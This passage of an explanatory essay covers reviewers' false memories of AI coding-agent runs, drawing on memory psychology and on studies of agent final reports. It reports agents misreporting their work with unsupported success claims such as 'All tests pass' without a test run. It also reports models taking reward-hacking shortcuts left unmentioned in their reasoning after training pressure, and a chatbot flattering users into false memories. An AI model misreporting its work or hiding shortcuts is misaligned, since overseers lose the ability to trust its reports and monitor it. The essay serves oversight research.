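Papenmeier and colleagues recommend hiding the outcome when officials review a disputed moment on video, because close attention may not be enough to prevent the effect. Experience may not be enough either, since elite referees, players and novices all showed the effect in an earlier study by the same group.

### Endings that people invent

Besides filling a gap before an ending, as in event completion, people also add an ending when the record stops too soon. *False Memories for Ending of Events* (Raykov, Varga and Bird, 2023) found this with clips from films and television. Half of the clips stopped just before an action was complete, for example as a batter was about to hit a baseball. A week later, participants watched the first few seconds again and described what they remembered, especially the end.

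Participants invented further events for 42.5% of the interrupted clips they remembered and 8.2% of the complete ones. In one interrupted clip, a boy jumps onto some ice, and one participant recalled the ice breaking apart and the boy eventually falling in. When a different group described the clips in the same session, the rates were much lower, but still higher for interrupted clips (12.4%) than for complete ones (2.1%).

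In another version of the experiment, some clips continued for about two seconds into a new scene. Participants did not mention the last action in 66% of these clips, compared with 49% of clips that stopped before an action was complete. Raykov and colleagues conclude that people tend to remember events as stopping at a natural end point, sometimes by adding an ending or leaving out a new beginning.

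An agent's run can also hit a limit partway through its work. If the shop run had stopped at step 8, a reviewer might wrongly remember a week later that the agent had saved the change. If the run had continued past step 9 and time had run out just after the agent began deleting old files, the reviewer might forget that the deletion had started.

People generally remembered how clips ended far better with the footage in front of them than when they had to describe the ending themselves. In one experiment, participants could replay a longer version of each clip and mark where the original had stopped. The main analysis showed no tendency to extend the interrupted clips. People usually marked the end slightly too early, and did so more for the complete clips. In a later analysis that counted only whether people marked the end too late, this error was more common for interrupted clips (31%) than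 for complete ones (22%), but Raykov and colleagues had not planned that analysis and treat it with caution.

### Longer activities

A kick takes a fraction of a second, but an agent may work for hours. Candan Şimşek, Aydın and Huff (2024), in *How does it end?*, used longer everyday activities, such as making breakfast or cleaning a room. They cut eight videos down to summaries lasting a little over a minute. Some summaries showed the turning points between parts of the activity, such as when a person finished folding clothes and started on the towels. Others showed only moments from the middle of each part. Half of the summaries also included an overall ending, such as a person leaving the kitchen with a full tray.

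Neither turning points nor overall endings reliably increased false recognition of unseen clips on their own, although the researchers had expected each to do so. The 137 participants made the most errors when a summary had both, but the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.038). In a second experiment, in which every summary had an overall ending, 88 participants made more false recognitions after seeing the ends of the parts than after seeing their beginnings. This finding, like the one from the football clips, suggests that people infer earlier events from their results.

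Participants who saw the turning points had to reject unseen clips from the middle, and vice versa, so some of the difference between the summaries may have arisen because one set of clips was easier to reject. That would not explain why adding an overall ending increased errors only for the turning points.

This experiment is closer than the others to how many people read a transcript. A reviewer who skims the main turning points of a run and then reads that it ended in success may later recognise intermediate steps that they never read, including some that the agent never took.

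### Disagreement over the cause

Researchers disagree about why event completion happens. Strickland and Keil first proposed that people infer the cause from its effect and remember it as though they had seen it. Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations*, emphasise continuous motion. They found that people filled in the missing moment equally often in familiar and unfamiliar settings, and that seeing the launched object continue on its path was enough to make them do so. In natural videos, a break in the path affected the false memories more than a visible change in the object did.

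Boger and Strickland (2025), in *Object persistence explains event completion*, propose a simpler explanation. Once people have seen an object take part in an event, they keep a mental record of it and later remember it as present throughout. In eight experiments, 317 people watched two-second animations of a ball being launched and then approaching a goal. The ball could be missing from either half. Participants then saw a frame with and without the ball and chose the version they remembered.

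If the ball had appeared in only one half, people often remembered it in the other. In the first experiment, they made this error 12.5 percentage points more often for the first half, and 18.1 points more often for the second, than when the animation had no ball at all. The effect persisted when Boger and Strickland then removed other possible causes one at a time, by taking out the human figures, making the ball jump from place to place, playing the animation backwards, replacing the ball with a blue monkey's head, putting a wall in the ball's path, and moving half of the event to a bright red room.

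The effect disappeared only when the false frame showed a different object from the one in the animation. Errors then rose by 3.0 and 1.8 points, increases too small to be reliable, compared with 36.6 and 32.3 points when the object was the same. Boger and Strickland take this as evidence that the object's persistence causes the effect. A more ordinary explanation may be that someone who has watched a ball can easily reject a picture of a monkey's head.

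The questions also differed. Boger and Strickland asked people whether a ball was present in a scene, while Strickland and Keil asked whether people had seen the moment of contact. A person can remember a ball as present without remembering that anyone kicked it. Persistence also doesn't easily explain the white-screen result, because the ball was in the scene before every cut, yet errors rose only with a matching outcome. It does help explain why about half of the participants' answers in the original study were wrong even without an ending that implied the kick. Perhaps persistence produces many of those errors and causal inference adds the rest. Boger and Strickland allow for this, since they accept that other cues can change the strength of the effect.

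If event completion depends on the path of a ball, it may not occur in readers of transcripts at all, because a log has no moving objects. The risk for written records is much greater if event completion depends on inferring causes from results.

### Does a successful ending imply a test?

All of the event-completion studies described here used video or animation, not agent logs. But readers also make backward inferences from text. Strickland and Keil cite an experiment in which people read that Dorothy poured water on a bonfire and that the bonfire went out. They were then quicker to confirm that water extinguishes fire than people who had read that she poured the water next to the bonfire. This shows that readers connect a result to its cause, but not that they later remember reading the connection. Bower's students did remember reading steps that were not in the text, though the text had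 no ending designed to imply them.

These results make a false memory of a test run plausible in the shop example. Tests can pass only if somebody runs them, so the agent's closing claim that they all pass implies the missing step, much as the flying ball implies the kick. The reviewer can also fill in the step from the general script for a code change, or from similar agent runs they have just read.

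A ball in flight is good evidence that something launched it, but "All tests pass" in a final report is only something the agent wrote. A reviewer who infers earlier steps from that sentence is assuming that the tests did pass.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions, which an experiment could test. One group of reviewers could read the shop run with its final report, a second without it, and a third with a report that mentions only the repair. If scripts alone produce the false memory, it should be about equally common in all three groups. If event completion contributes, the false memory should be most common in the group that read "All tests pass." The researchers would need to ask whether reviewers remember seeing the test command in the log, since a reviewer who merely believes the agent's report might answer yes to a vaguer question.

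### How accurate is memory overall?

In a 1983 review of research, the psychologists Joseph Alba and Lynn Hasher objected to the idea that general knowledge dominates what people remember. They argued that memories are much more detailed, and distortions less common, than that idea implies.

Bower's results give some support to the view that people generally remember what they read. Per story, his students recalled between 1.8 and 3.8 times as many stated steps as unstated ones, even though the script contained more unstated steps. Students who read one version recalled 38% of its eight stated steps and only about 7% of the unstated ones, which the researchers roughly assumed to number twelve. In the recognition test, students also rated stated steps higher on average under every condition.

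A person who relies on a reviewer's account needs to know how much of it is false. After the students read one version of a script, 19% of what they wrote was typical steps that the story had not stated. After two or three versions, the share was around 30%. These students had read eight-line stories less than an hour earlier and were trying to reproduce the exact words.

Overall accuracy can also hide an error at the one point that matters. Strickland and Keil's three groups were right about 79%, 79% and 78% of the pictures, with no reliable difference between them, even though the people who saw the ball fly away had a distinctly worse memory of the missing kick. A reviewer could likewise answer nearly every question about the shop run correctly and still be wrong about the tests.

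How much such an error matters also depends on the kind of record. If a story doesn't mention John entering the doctor's office, he presumably did so anyway, so a reader who remembers reading it is wrong about the text but right about what happened. An action log is supposed to contain every command the agent ran. If it has no test command, the agent did not run the tests, and a reviewer who remembers one is also wrong about what happened.

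## What an agent's final report leaves out

Many developers never read the action log. They give a coding agent a task, do something else, and come back to read its final report, perhaps glancing at a few of the changed lines. They can't misremember steps they never read, but what they know about the run depends on what the agent included in the report.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures how much of an agent's work its final report includes. The study used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. A session can leave a stated plan and a final report, both written by the agent, and an action log. The researchers compared the plan and the report with the log.

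All the sessions involve coding, and 82.9% of them come from a single tool, Claude Code. The researchers looked for a collection of sessions from other kinds of work for comparison, but one candidate recorded only the agents' actions and nothing the agents had written.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared prose with tool calls by sorting both into six types of action, including reading, writing and executing (running a command or a test). A language model first listed the steps in each plan and the claims in each report. The researchers checked 50 passages by hand and found that 33 of the 171 planned steps the model had listed were not in the text. They considered the lists accurate enough to use.

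### How much of the work a report mentions

The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If a claim named a file or command, a simple rule matched it to the first log entry containing that name. A language model acting as a judge handled most of the other claims. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

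The log of the shop run has eight actions, since step 5 is commentary and step 10 is the report. In the report, "I fixed the double discount" matches step 6, and "added a test for it" matches step 8. "All tests pass" matches no action, because the agent never ran the tests. The report therefore covers two of the eight actions, and omission is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

Across 5,115 real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, meaning that reports mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. Much of this is due to length. A report with four claims can match at most four of 59 actions, and readers don't want a list of every file the agent opened.

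But the measure gives every action the same weight. In the whole collection, 1,148 actions matched patterns for commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Leaving one of these out of a report raises omission by the same amount as leaving out a file listing, so the average doesn't show how often reports leave out important actions.

The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored the list against the log using F1, which combines precision (how much of the list is in the log) and recall (how much of the log is on the list). F1 averaged 0.202 over 5,289 sessions.

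For the shop run, the list would probably be "write, write, execute". The log contains two writes and one execute, so precision is 3/3, recall is 3/8, and F1 is 0.55. The score compares only action types, so the "execute" implied by "All tests pass" counts as a match for step 9, where the agent saved the change.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take the average F1 score of 0.202 to mean that the lists recovered about a fifth of the log. That is generous, because F1 does not measure the share of the log recovered. If everything on a list were correct, that score would mean the list covered only about 11% of the log.

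No human readers took part. The researchers told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, which people tend to do with scripts. A developer who read only the shop report might well list a test run among the agent's actions.

A sparse report also does little to predict whether the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened than in the rest.

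### When the work departs from the plan

Agents often do something other than what they planned, sometimes for good reasons, such as finding a simpler repair. Divergence measures how far the work departed from the plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

P is the sequence of action types in the plan, L is the sequence in the log, and |P| is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, even if other actions come in between. Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in order and 1 if it contains none of them.

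A second measure, repair, compares the report (R) with both of the other records:

repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the work the agent did. Suppose the agent in the shop run had begun by writing that it would read the checkout code, remove the second discount, run the tests and save the change.

| Record | Sequence of action types |
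|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute, execute |
| Action log | read, read, read, read, write, read, write, execute |
| Final report | write, write, execute |

The plan and the log share "read, write, execute", so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The report shares two of its three items with the plan and all three with the log, so repair is 2/3 − 3/3, or about −0.33. The negative value means the report is closer to the log than to the plan. The measure doesn't detect that "All tests pass" is unfounded, because it counts both running tests and saving a change as "execute" actions.

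If the agent had instead reported reading the code, removing the discount, running the tests and saving the change, its report would have repeated the whole plan, and repair would be 4/4 − 3/4 = 0.25.

In the 2,646 sessions with a stated plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Median repair was zero in the 2,327 sessions where it could be calculated, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose with divergence, by an estimated 0.771 as divergence went from 0 to 1. In the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, the order of actions in the report was usually closer to the plan than to the log.

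Some of this slope comes from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. As divergence increases, higher repair scores become possible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, which barely changed the slope (0.731), but this does not remove the link that the formulas create between divergence and repair. Pairing each plan and log with a report from another session would show how much of the slope the formulas produce on their own.

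Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that this result might arise because training favours coherent stories, or because agents use the plan as an outline when they summarise. Their data can't distinguish these explanations, and the result isn't evidence that agents intend to mislead anyone. Either way, a reviewer who reads the plan and then a matching report may take the match as confirmation, although the agent wrote both.

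### Results without the actions that would produce them

Outcome claims made up 32.0% of the claims in the reports. To check one, a reviewer has to find an action that established the result, and sometimes no such action exists. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give these examples from the claims they checked by hand. (A pull request, or PR, is a proposal to change a project's shared code.)

| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Hand coding |
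|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions that read files or run commands; every command is a text search through the test files | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits, and a command that lists changes, but no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect an automated build, but none that creates a pull request | Unsupported |
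| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Supported |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts a review comment | Supported |

The first case closely resembles the shop run. A reviewer skimming that log would see the names of test files in one command after another and could easily think the agent had run the tests. Other reports gave numbers that nobody could check from the log, such as a claim of 62 new tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that review screens flag claims about outcomes when the log contains no action that verifies them.

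The study doesn't establish how common unsupported claims are. Its model judge found no support for 35.3% of claims, but the judge failed a check in which the researchers took 99 of the claims it had judged and decided, without seeing its verdicts, whether anything in the log supported each one.

| Hand coding | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

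They agreed with the judge on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Given how often each side said "supported", chance alone would produce about 45% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement: (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.185 is very poor.

The judge also erred mostly by being too lenient, accepting 37 claims that the researchers rejected and rejecting only seven that they accepted. The true rate of unsupported claims is therefore probably higher than 35.3%, but the study gives no reliable estimate of how much higher, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from the figure. They rejected 64% of the 99 claims they checked by hand, but that rate can't be used instead, because they chose those claims to cover each of the judge's verdicts and only from claims that the simple rules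 could not match.

The judge also helped match claims to actions for the omission score. Because it was too generous, it probably counted some actions as mentioned when they weren't. For instance, if it had matched "All tests pass" to step 7, where the agent opened the test file, omission in the shop run would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.625. The real omission figure is therefore likely somewhat above 0.906.

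### How often reports are wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate from the same collection, because people made the judgements. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). The similarity to 35.3% is a coincidence, because that figure is a share of claims, not reports.

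Yang and colleagues separately sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken or when. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so the proportions may differ among unnoticed errors.

In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. In another, an agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy on a live service. The health check was real, but it described the previous version. A reviewer who only checked that the log contained a push or a health check would have accepted both reports.

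Skipping the tests, as in the shop run, may be less common. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, found that Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps where the study could read their tool calls. The study still confirmed 13 overstated claims across the agents. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted only claims of verification that were not supported by any relevant check after the last code change. It found them in 22 of 510 complete runs (4%) in one arm of an experiment and 32 of 510 (6%) in the other. These rates are much lower than 37%, but they cover only one kind of wrong claim.

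An agent's report of failure may be more reliable than its report of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest reviewers should spend most of their checking time on claims of success.

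Asking the agent to check its work again may only produce another report. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes a case from 2026 in which a developer asked an agent to verify every part of a task. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and worked together. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

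### Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention

A reviewer who distrusts the final report can read the reasoning the agent wrote as it worked, but training can make that less informative too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a good mark without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer.

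Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

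If the 26% increase means that the model took 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell from 89 to about 80. A reviewer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a slight improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Like Google, Anthropic has made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to similar pressure in about 8% of training episodes.

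These figures show that a reviewer can't conclude that an agent took no shortcut just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. The action log may still contain the shortcut, but the reviewer has to recognise it without the agent's help, and may already have read in the agent's report that the work went well. Google measured the model's reasoning rather than its final reports, so the figures don't show how often an agent leaves a shortcut out of the message a developer reads.

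## How reading a wrong report changes memory of the record

The action log of the shop run contains no test run, but the agent's final report ends with "All tests pass." A developer who reads the log and then the report may later remember the tests as part of the log. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, in which people remember an event less accurately after they read or hear something wrong about it.

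Most of the evidence comes from research on witnesses to crimes and accidents, who usually watched the event. *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* notes that some researchers have used a written text as the original event instead. Those studies are closer to transcript review. Nobody appears to have run the experiment with an agent's log and report.

### The stop sign and the yield sign

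Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, used a design that hundreds of later studies followed. It has three stages:

1. The participants, 195 students, watched 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half saw a stop sign at the junction, and the rest saw a yield sign.
2. They answered 20 questions about the slides. One asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign (or the yield sign). For about half of the students, this question named the wrong sign.
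3. After spending twenty minutes on an unrelated story, they looked at pairs of slides and chose the one they had seen before. One pair differed only in the sign.

Students chose the correct sign 75% of the time when their question had named it, but only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing, when their question had named the wrong sign.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to reading an agent's final report. Eighty people watched slides of a different accident and later read a three-paragraph description of it, supposedly written by someone who had much more time to look at the slides. For example, someone who had seen skis leaning against a tree might read that a shovel was there. People chose the right slide 70.8% of the time if the description left the detail out, but only 55.3% of the time if it got the detail wrong. A reviewer might similarly assume that an agent's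 account of its run is more accurate than their own.

The timing of the wrong information also mattered. In an experiment with 648 students, some answered the questions straight after the slides and others just before the final test, which could be up to a week later. Among students who were not tested immediately, those who read the wrong sign early were right 46% of the time, while those who read it just before the test were right 31.5% of the time. The second group were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Loftus and colleagues suggest that a memory is easier to change once it has weakened. They could not explain why a 1977 study, in which the later information was a famous person's name, had found the opposite.

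If the timing result applies to transcripts, a reviewer is in the worse position when they read a log on Monday and the final report on Thursday, just before writing a verdict. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues repeated this experiment online in *The misinformation effect*, using an accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and statements from supposed fellow witnesses. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, lists the attempt as successful because misled participants again reported the correct sign less often.

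In these experiments, the wrong information replaced one detail with another. A report could do this by naming the basket file when the agent had edited the checkout file. "All tests pass" is different because it implies an event that never happened. In earlier work, Loftus had also studied such additions by asking people how fast a sports car was going when it passed a barn. The film showed no barn, but the question made people more likely to say later that they had seen one.

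### How large the effect is

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, reports an average effect of g = 0.735 (95% confidence interval 0.663 to 0.808). Here g is the difference in accuracy between misled people and others, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average misled person does worse than about 77% of people who read nothing wrong.

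An earlier version of the meta-analysis, covering 432 studies, found g = 0.659 with a far wider interval, from 0.196 to 1.122. Adding 48 studies would narrow the interval only slightly, so most of the change probably comes from how the researchers analysed the data.

The narrow interval is for the average effect, and individual results vary widely around it. The newer version estimates their variance at 0.697, a standard deviation of about 0.83, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, nearly a fifth would be zero or in the opposite direction. The meta-analysis suggests treating the misinformation effect as a family of related phenomena, so it would be unwise to apply the average to transcript reviewers.

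The effect was larger in studies where people who were not misled remembered the event well, perhaps partly because people who remember little have less accuracy to lose. A good memory doesn't seem to protect people much. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people who can recall their own past in extraordinary detail were as likely as anyone else to accept misinformation.

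### What happens to the original memory

In 1978, Loftus and her colleagues thought that the new information became part of the memory of the accident and altered it. They accepted that their results also fitted a second possibility, that both versions stay in memory and people recall the newer one. A brain-imaging study, *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, supports the second possibility. When people gave false answers, activity patterns for the wrong and original information competed in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

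People may also remember both versions but confuse their sources. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) found that people can remember a statement well without remembering where they read it. They showed 101 people 84 trivia statements, each on a mock-up of one of six websites. AI wrote the content on three of the sites, such as ChatGPT, and people wrote it on the other three. Participants then matched each of these statements and 42 new ones to a website, or marked it as new.

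Metzger and colleagues estimated from the pattern of errors that participants had a 79% chance of recognising whether a statement was old or new. If a statement came from an AI site, they had an estimated 1% chance of remembering which site, and if they had forgotten the site, a zero chance of remembering that it was an AI site. The same two estimates for human-written sites were only slightly higher (5% and 12%), so participants may have paid little attention to sources of any kind, and the researchers had not asked them to. A reviewer has more reason to notice the difference between a log and a report, though both often appear in the same window.

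In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard test could produce the effect even if misinformation left the original memory unchanged. Some people never noticed the skis or have forgotten them. They would guess if they hadn't read the false description, and half would guess right. But some who read it remember the shovel it mentioned and choose that. The invented numbers below show the result for two groups of 100 people who remember the slides equally well.

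| | Description omits the detail | Description gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remember the skis and choose them | 40 | 40 |
| Remember only the shovel and choose it | 0 | 30 |
| Remember neither and guess right | 30 | 15 |
| Remember neither and guess wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Total correct | 70 | 55 |

These totals are almost the same as the real ones, 70.8% and 55.3%, although nobody's memory of the skis has changed.

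McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore replaced the suggested item in the test with a new one, so people in this example would choose between the skis and, say, a sledge. The 30 who remember only the shovel would have to guess, 15 would guess right, and both groups would score 70. Any remaining gap would have to come from damage to the original memory. Blank and Launay (2014) report in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* that a later meta-analysis found a small but reliable gap. Loftus and Schooler (1985) accepted part of the criticism. They agreed that a person who picks the suggested item may have an altered memory, may never have taken in the original, or may be trying to please the researcher.

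Guessing can't explain everything in the 1978 experiments, though. Students who read nothing about the sign and took the test immediately were right up to 87% of the time, which by the arithmetic in the table means about 74 in 100 remembered the sign. If guessing were the only cause, misled students tested equally soon should have scored at least 74%, but they scored well below 50%. Each group had only 24 students, but the gap is large. Some students who would otherwise have remembered the sign must have lost the memory or trusted the question more than their own memory.

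Loftus and her colleagues tested whether students were knowingly going along with the question. After a similar experiment, they explained its purpose and asked each student which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong sign, only two (12%) said they had seen one sign and read about the other.

All of these accounts can lead a reviewer to the same wrong verdict. A developer who doesn't remember whether the tests ran, and believes the agent's report that they did, will record that they ran even though their memory is undamaged.

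The accounts do differ on how to prevent the error. Under the principle of discrepancy detection, people are more likely to change what they remember if they don't immediately notice that new information conflicts with it. They reject obviously wrong information, as they did in a 1979 experiment that O'Donnell and Chan (2025) set out to repeat in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?* A report that named the wrong file would conflict with a line in the log, whereas "All tests pass" conflicts only with the absence of a line, which is much harder to remember.

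### Experiments with text written by AI

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the reviewer's situation, because its 432 participants read both the original account and a later report. They first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-written police report that was either accurate or contained errors. They then took memory tests and gave their impressions of the incident.

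The errors made people's memories less accurate and affected how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Developers who identify with the tools they build may be similarly open to an agent's version of events, but that is a guess.

Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards: having people actively look for errors in the report, and showing them footage from the officer's body camera. They describe the safeguards as largely effective, but in a conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they call the protection partial. Any reviewer can look for errors, and the log could serve as the footage did if the reviewer opens it again. Having seen the footage once may not be enough, because Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled* reports earlier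 research in which false police reports appeared to change people's memories of body-camera video.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) compared reading a summary with talking to a chatbot. Each of the 180 participants read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, then did a short unrelated task. After that, one group did nothing further. Two groups read an honest or a misleading summary written by a language model, and two discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, five of them about the false information.

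People who talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories and the fewest true ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but they use "significantly" only for the chatbot's effect. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that people who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control and honest groups, but that the difference could have been due to chance.

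This result is weak evidence that summaries are harmless, because each group had only 36 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect as large as the fifty-year average nearly nine times in ten, but an effect half that size only about one time in three. The participants also answered soon after reading the article, when they could still remember much of it. A reviewer who relies on a final report several days later may be easier to mislead.

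The chatbot's larger effect is a reason for caution when a reviewer questions an agent about its own run. An earlier paper, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), tested this kind of exchange with misleading questions. In the study, 200 people watched a video of a robbery, and some then answered questions about details that were not in it. People who talked to a chatbot that praised their wrong answers later reported 36.4% of the false details, compared with 21.6% for people who answered the same questions in a survey and 10.8% for people who had not been questioned. An agent that agrees with a reviewer's mistaken guess could have a similar effect.

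Wrong information can also change how people reason about the evidence in front of them. In *When Hallucinations Travel*, participants read standard information about medicines, received an AI system's reply containing errors that varied in seriousness, and chose a medicine. In the first study, with 295 people, more serious errors shifted participants' understanding of a risk and made them more confused about where information had come from. They were most confused about this when the reply included an invented explanation of cause and effect.

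In the second study, 242 people talked through their decisions. When the errors were more serious, they used more of the AI's claims, evaluated them less critically and relied less on the original information. Perhaps a false claim is harder to trace once it has become a reason for a conclusion. If an agent writes "all tests pass, so the discount fault is fixed", a developer who accepts the conclusion may have trouble separating it from the claim about the tests.

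### Whether warnings help

Blank and Launay pooled 155 effect sizes from 25 papers on warnings that people received after the misinformation and just before the memory test. On average, a warning reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its size. It did so by helping people who had been misled, with almost no harm to other people's memories.

A warning given just before the test comes too late to change what people stored. If it helps them remember the correct detail, they must still have had some memory of it, so in those cases the misinformation can't have erased the original memory.

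The warnings differed in how much they revealed. The table pairs the main types with versions that could apply to the shop run.

| Type of warning | Example from the research | Version for the shop run |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are possible | An inexperienced police cadet wrote the account, so parts may be inaccurate | Agents' final reports may contain false claims |
| Errors are present | Some items in the questions were not in the slides | This report contains at least one false claim |
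| The account has no correct answers | No correct answer on the test appears in the story | None of the correct answers on the verdict form appear in the report |
| A specific detail is wrong | The woman in the slides did not have cereal | The agent did not run the tests |
| The reason for the errors | The researchers explain why they planted false details | The log and the report may give two different answers, so check the source of each |
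| The source is unreliable | The driver gave this account in court from her own point of view | The agent wrote this report about its own work |

Warnings that explained the experiment seemed to work especially well, although only three studies had used them. The most specific warnings, which identify the false claim, are of little use to a reviewer, because anyone who knows which claim is false has already checked the log. Development teams can realistically warn reviewers that errors are possible, explain why, and remind them of who wrote the report. Such warnings are justified because agents' reports often contain unsupported claims.

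Warnings did little for people who studied the word lists described earlier, but those false memories came from the participants' own associations, whereas a reviewer who distrusts a final report at least knows which source to doubt. A warning about the report may also help people who review many similar runs. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* found that when people had to remember one of several similar events, warnings made them less likely to accept wrong details in a recognition test.

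Loftus and colleagues note in their 2025 history that warnings did nothing in some studies and eliminated the misinformation effect in others. Early studies found that warnings worked better before people read the misinformation than afterwards, but a 2020 study found both about equally helpful. Warnings given beforehand also seem to wear off after long delays.

Repetition may be a particular problem. In a 1996 experiment that the same history describes, people watched a film of a burglary and a car chase, and the researchers then suggested false details once or three times. Details suggested three times misled people more than details suggested once, especially if the suggestions came in different forms, such as speech and writing. A 2003 study found that warnings did not help with repeated misinformation, but a 2022 study found that they did. An agent can easily repeat a claim about tests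 in its commentary, in the note attached to a saved change, and in the final report.

### Recalling the run before reading the report

Suppose that, before opening the final report, the developer closes the log and tries to recall what the agent did. Recalling something usually strengthens the memory, so this should help the developer resist a false claim. In the 1978 experiments, students who answered questions that did not mention the sign straight after the slides remembered it about 15 percentage points better over the next day than those who answered later. The difference was not statistically reliable across all the delays.

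*Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* found that both younger and older adults were more misled by an inaccurate account of an event if they had first answered questions about the event. Early recall helped them learn the misinformation when they read it, and it also made the details they had recalled more open to interference. *Telling a good story* describes the usual procedure for these experiments, in which people watch a video, some of them answer questions about it, everyone reads an account that contains errors, and everyone takes a final test.

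Later research complicates this finding. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* reports that the direction of the effect depends on the delay. The fifty-year meta-analysis found that an earlier test made no significant difference overall, which could mean that it has no effect or that opposite effects cancel out. In a 2010 experiment by Thomas, Bulevich and Chan, a warning that the account might be unreliable removed the extra harm from being tested first. A developer who recalls the run before reading the agent's report should therefore probably also be reminded that the report may be wrong.

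In all of these experiments, people answered from memory with nothing to consult. A developer who writes "no test command between steps 8 and 9" while the log is open can still consult that note after reading "All tests pass," even if their memory of the log becomes less reliable.

### Reading the report before the log

Reviewers often read the final report before the log because the report is short. The report can then affect how they read the log and what they later believe about it, but it can't alter a memory of the log that they haven't formed yet.

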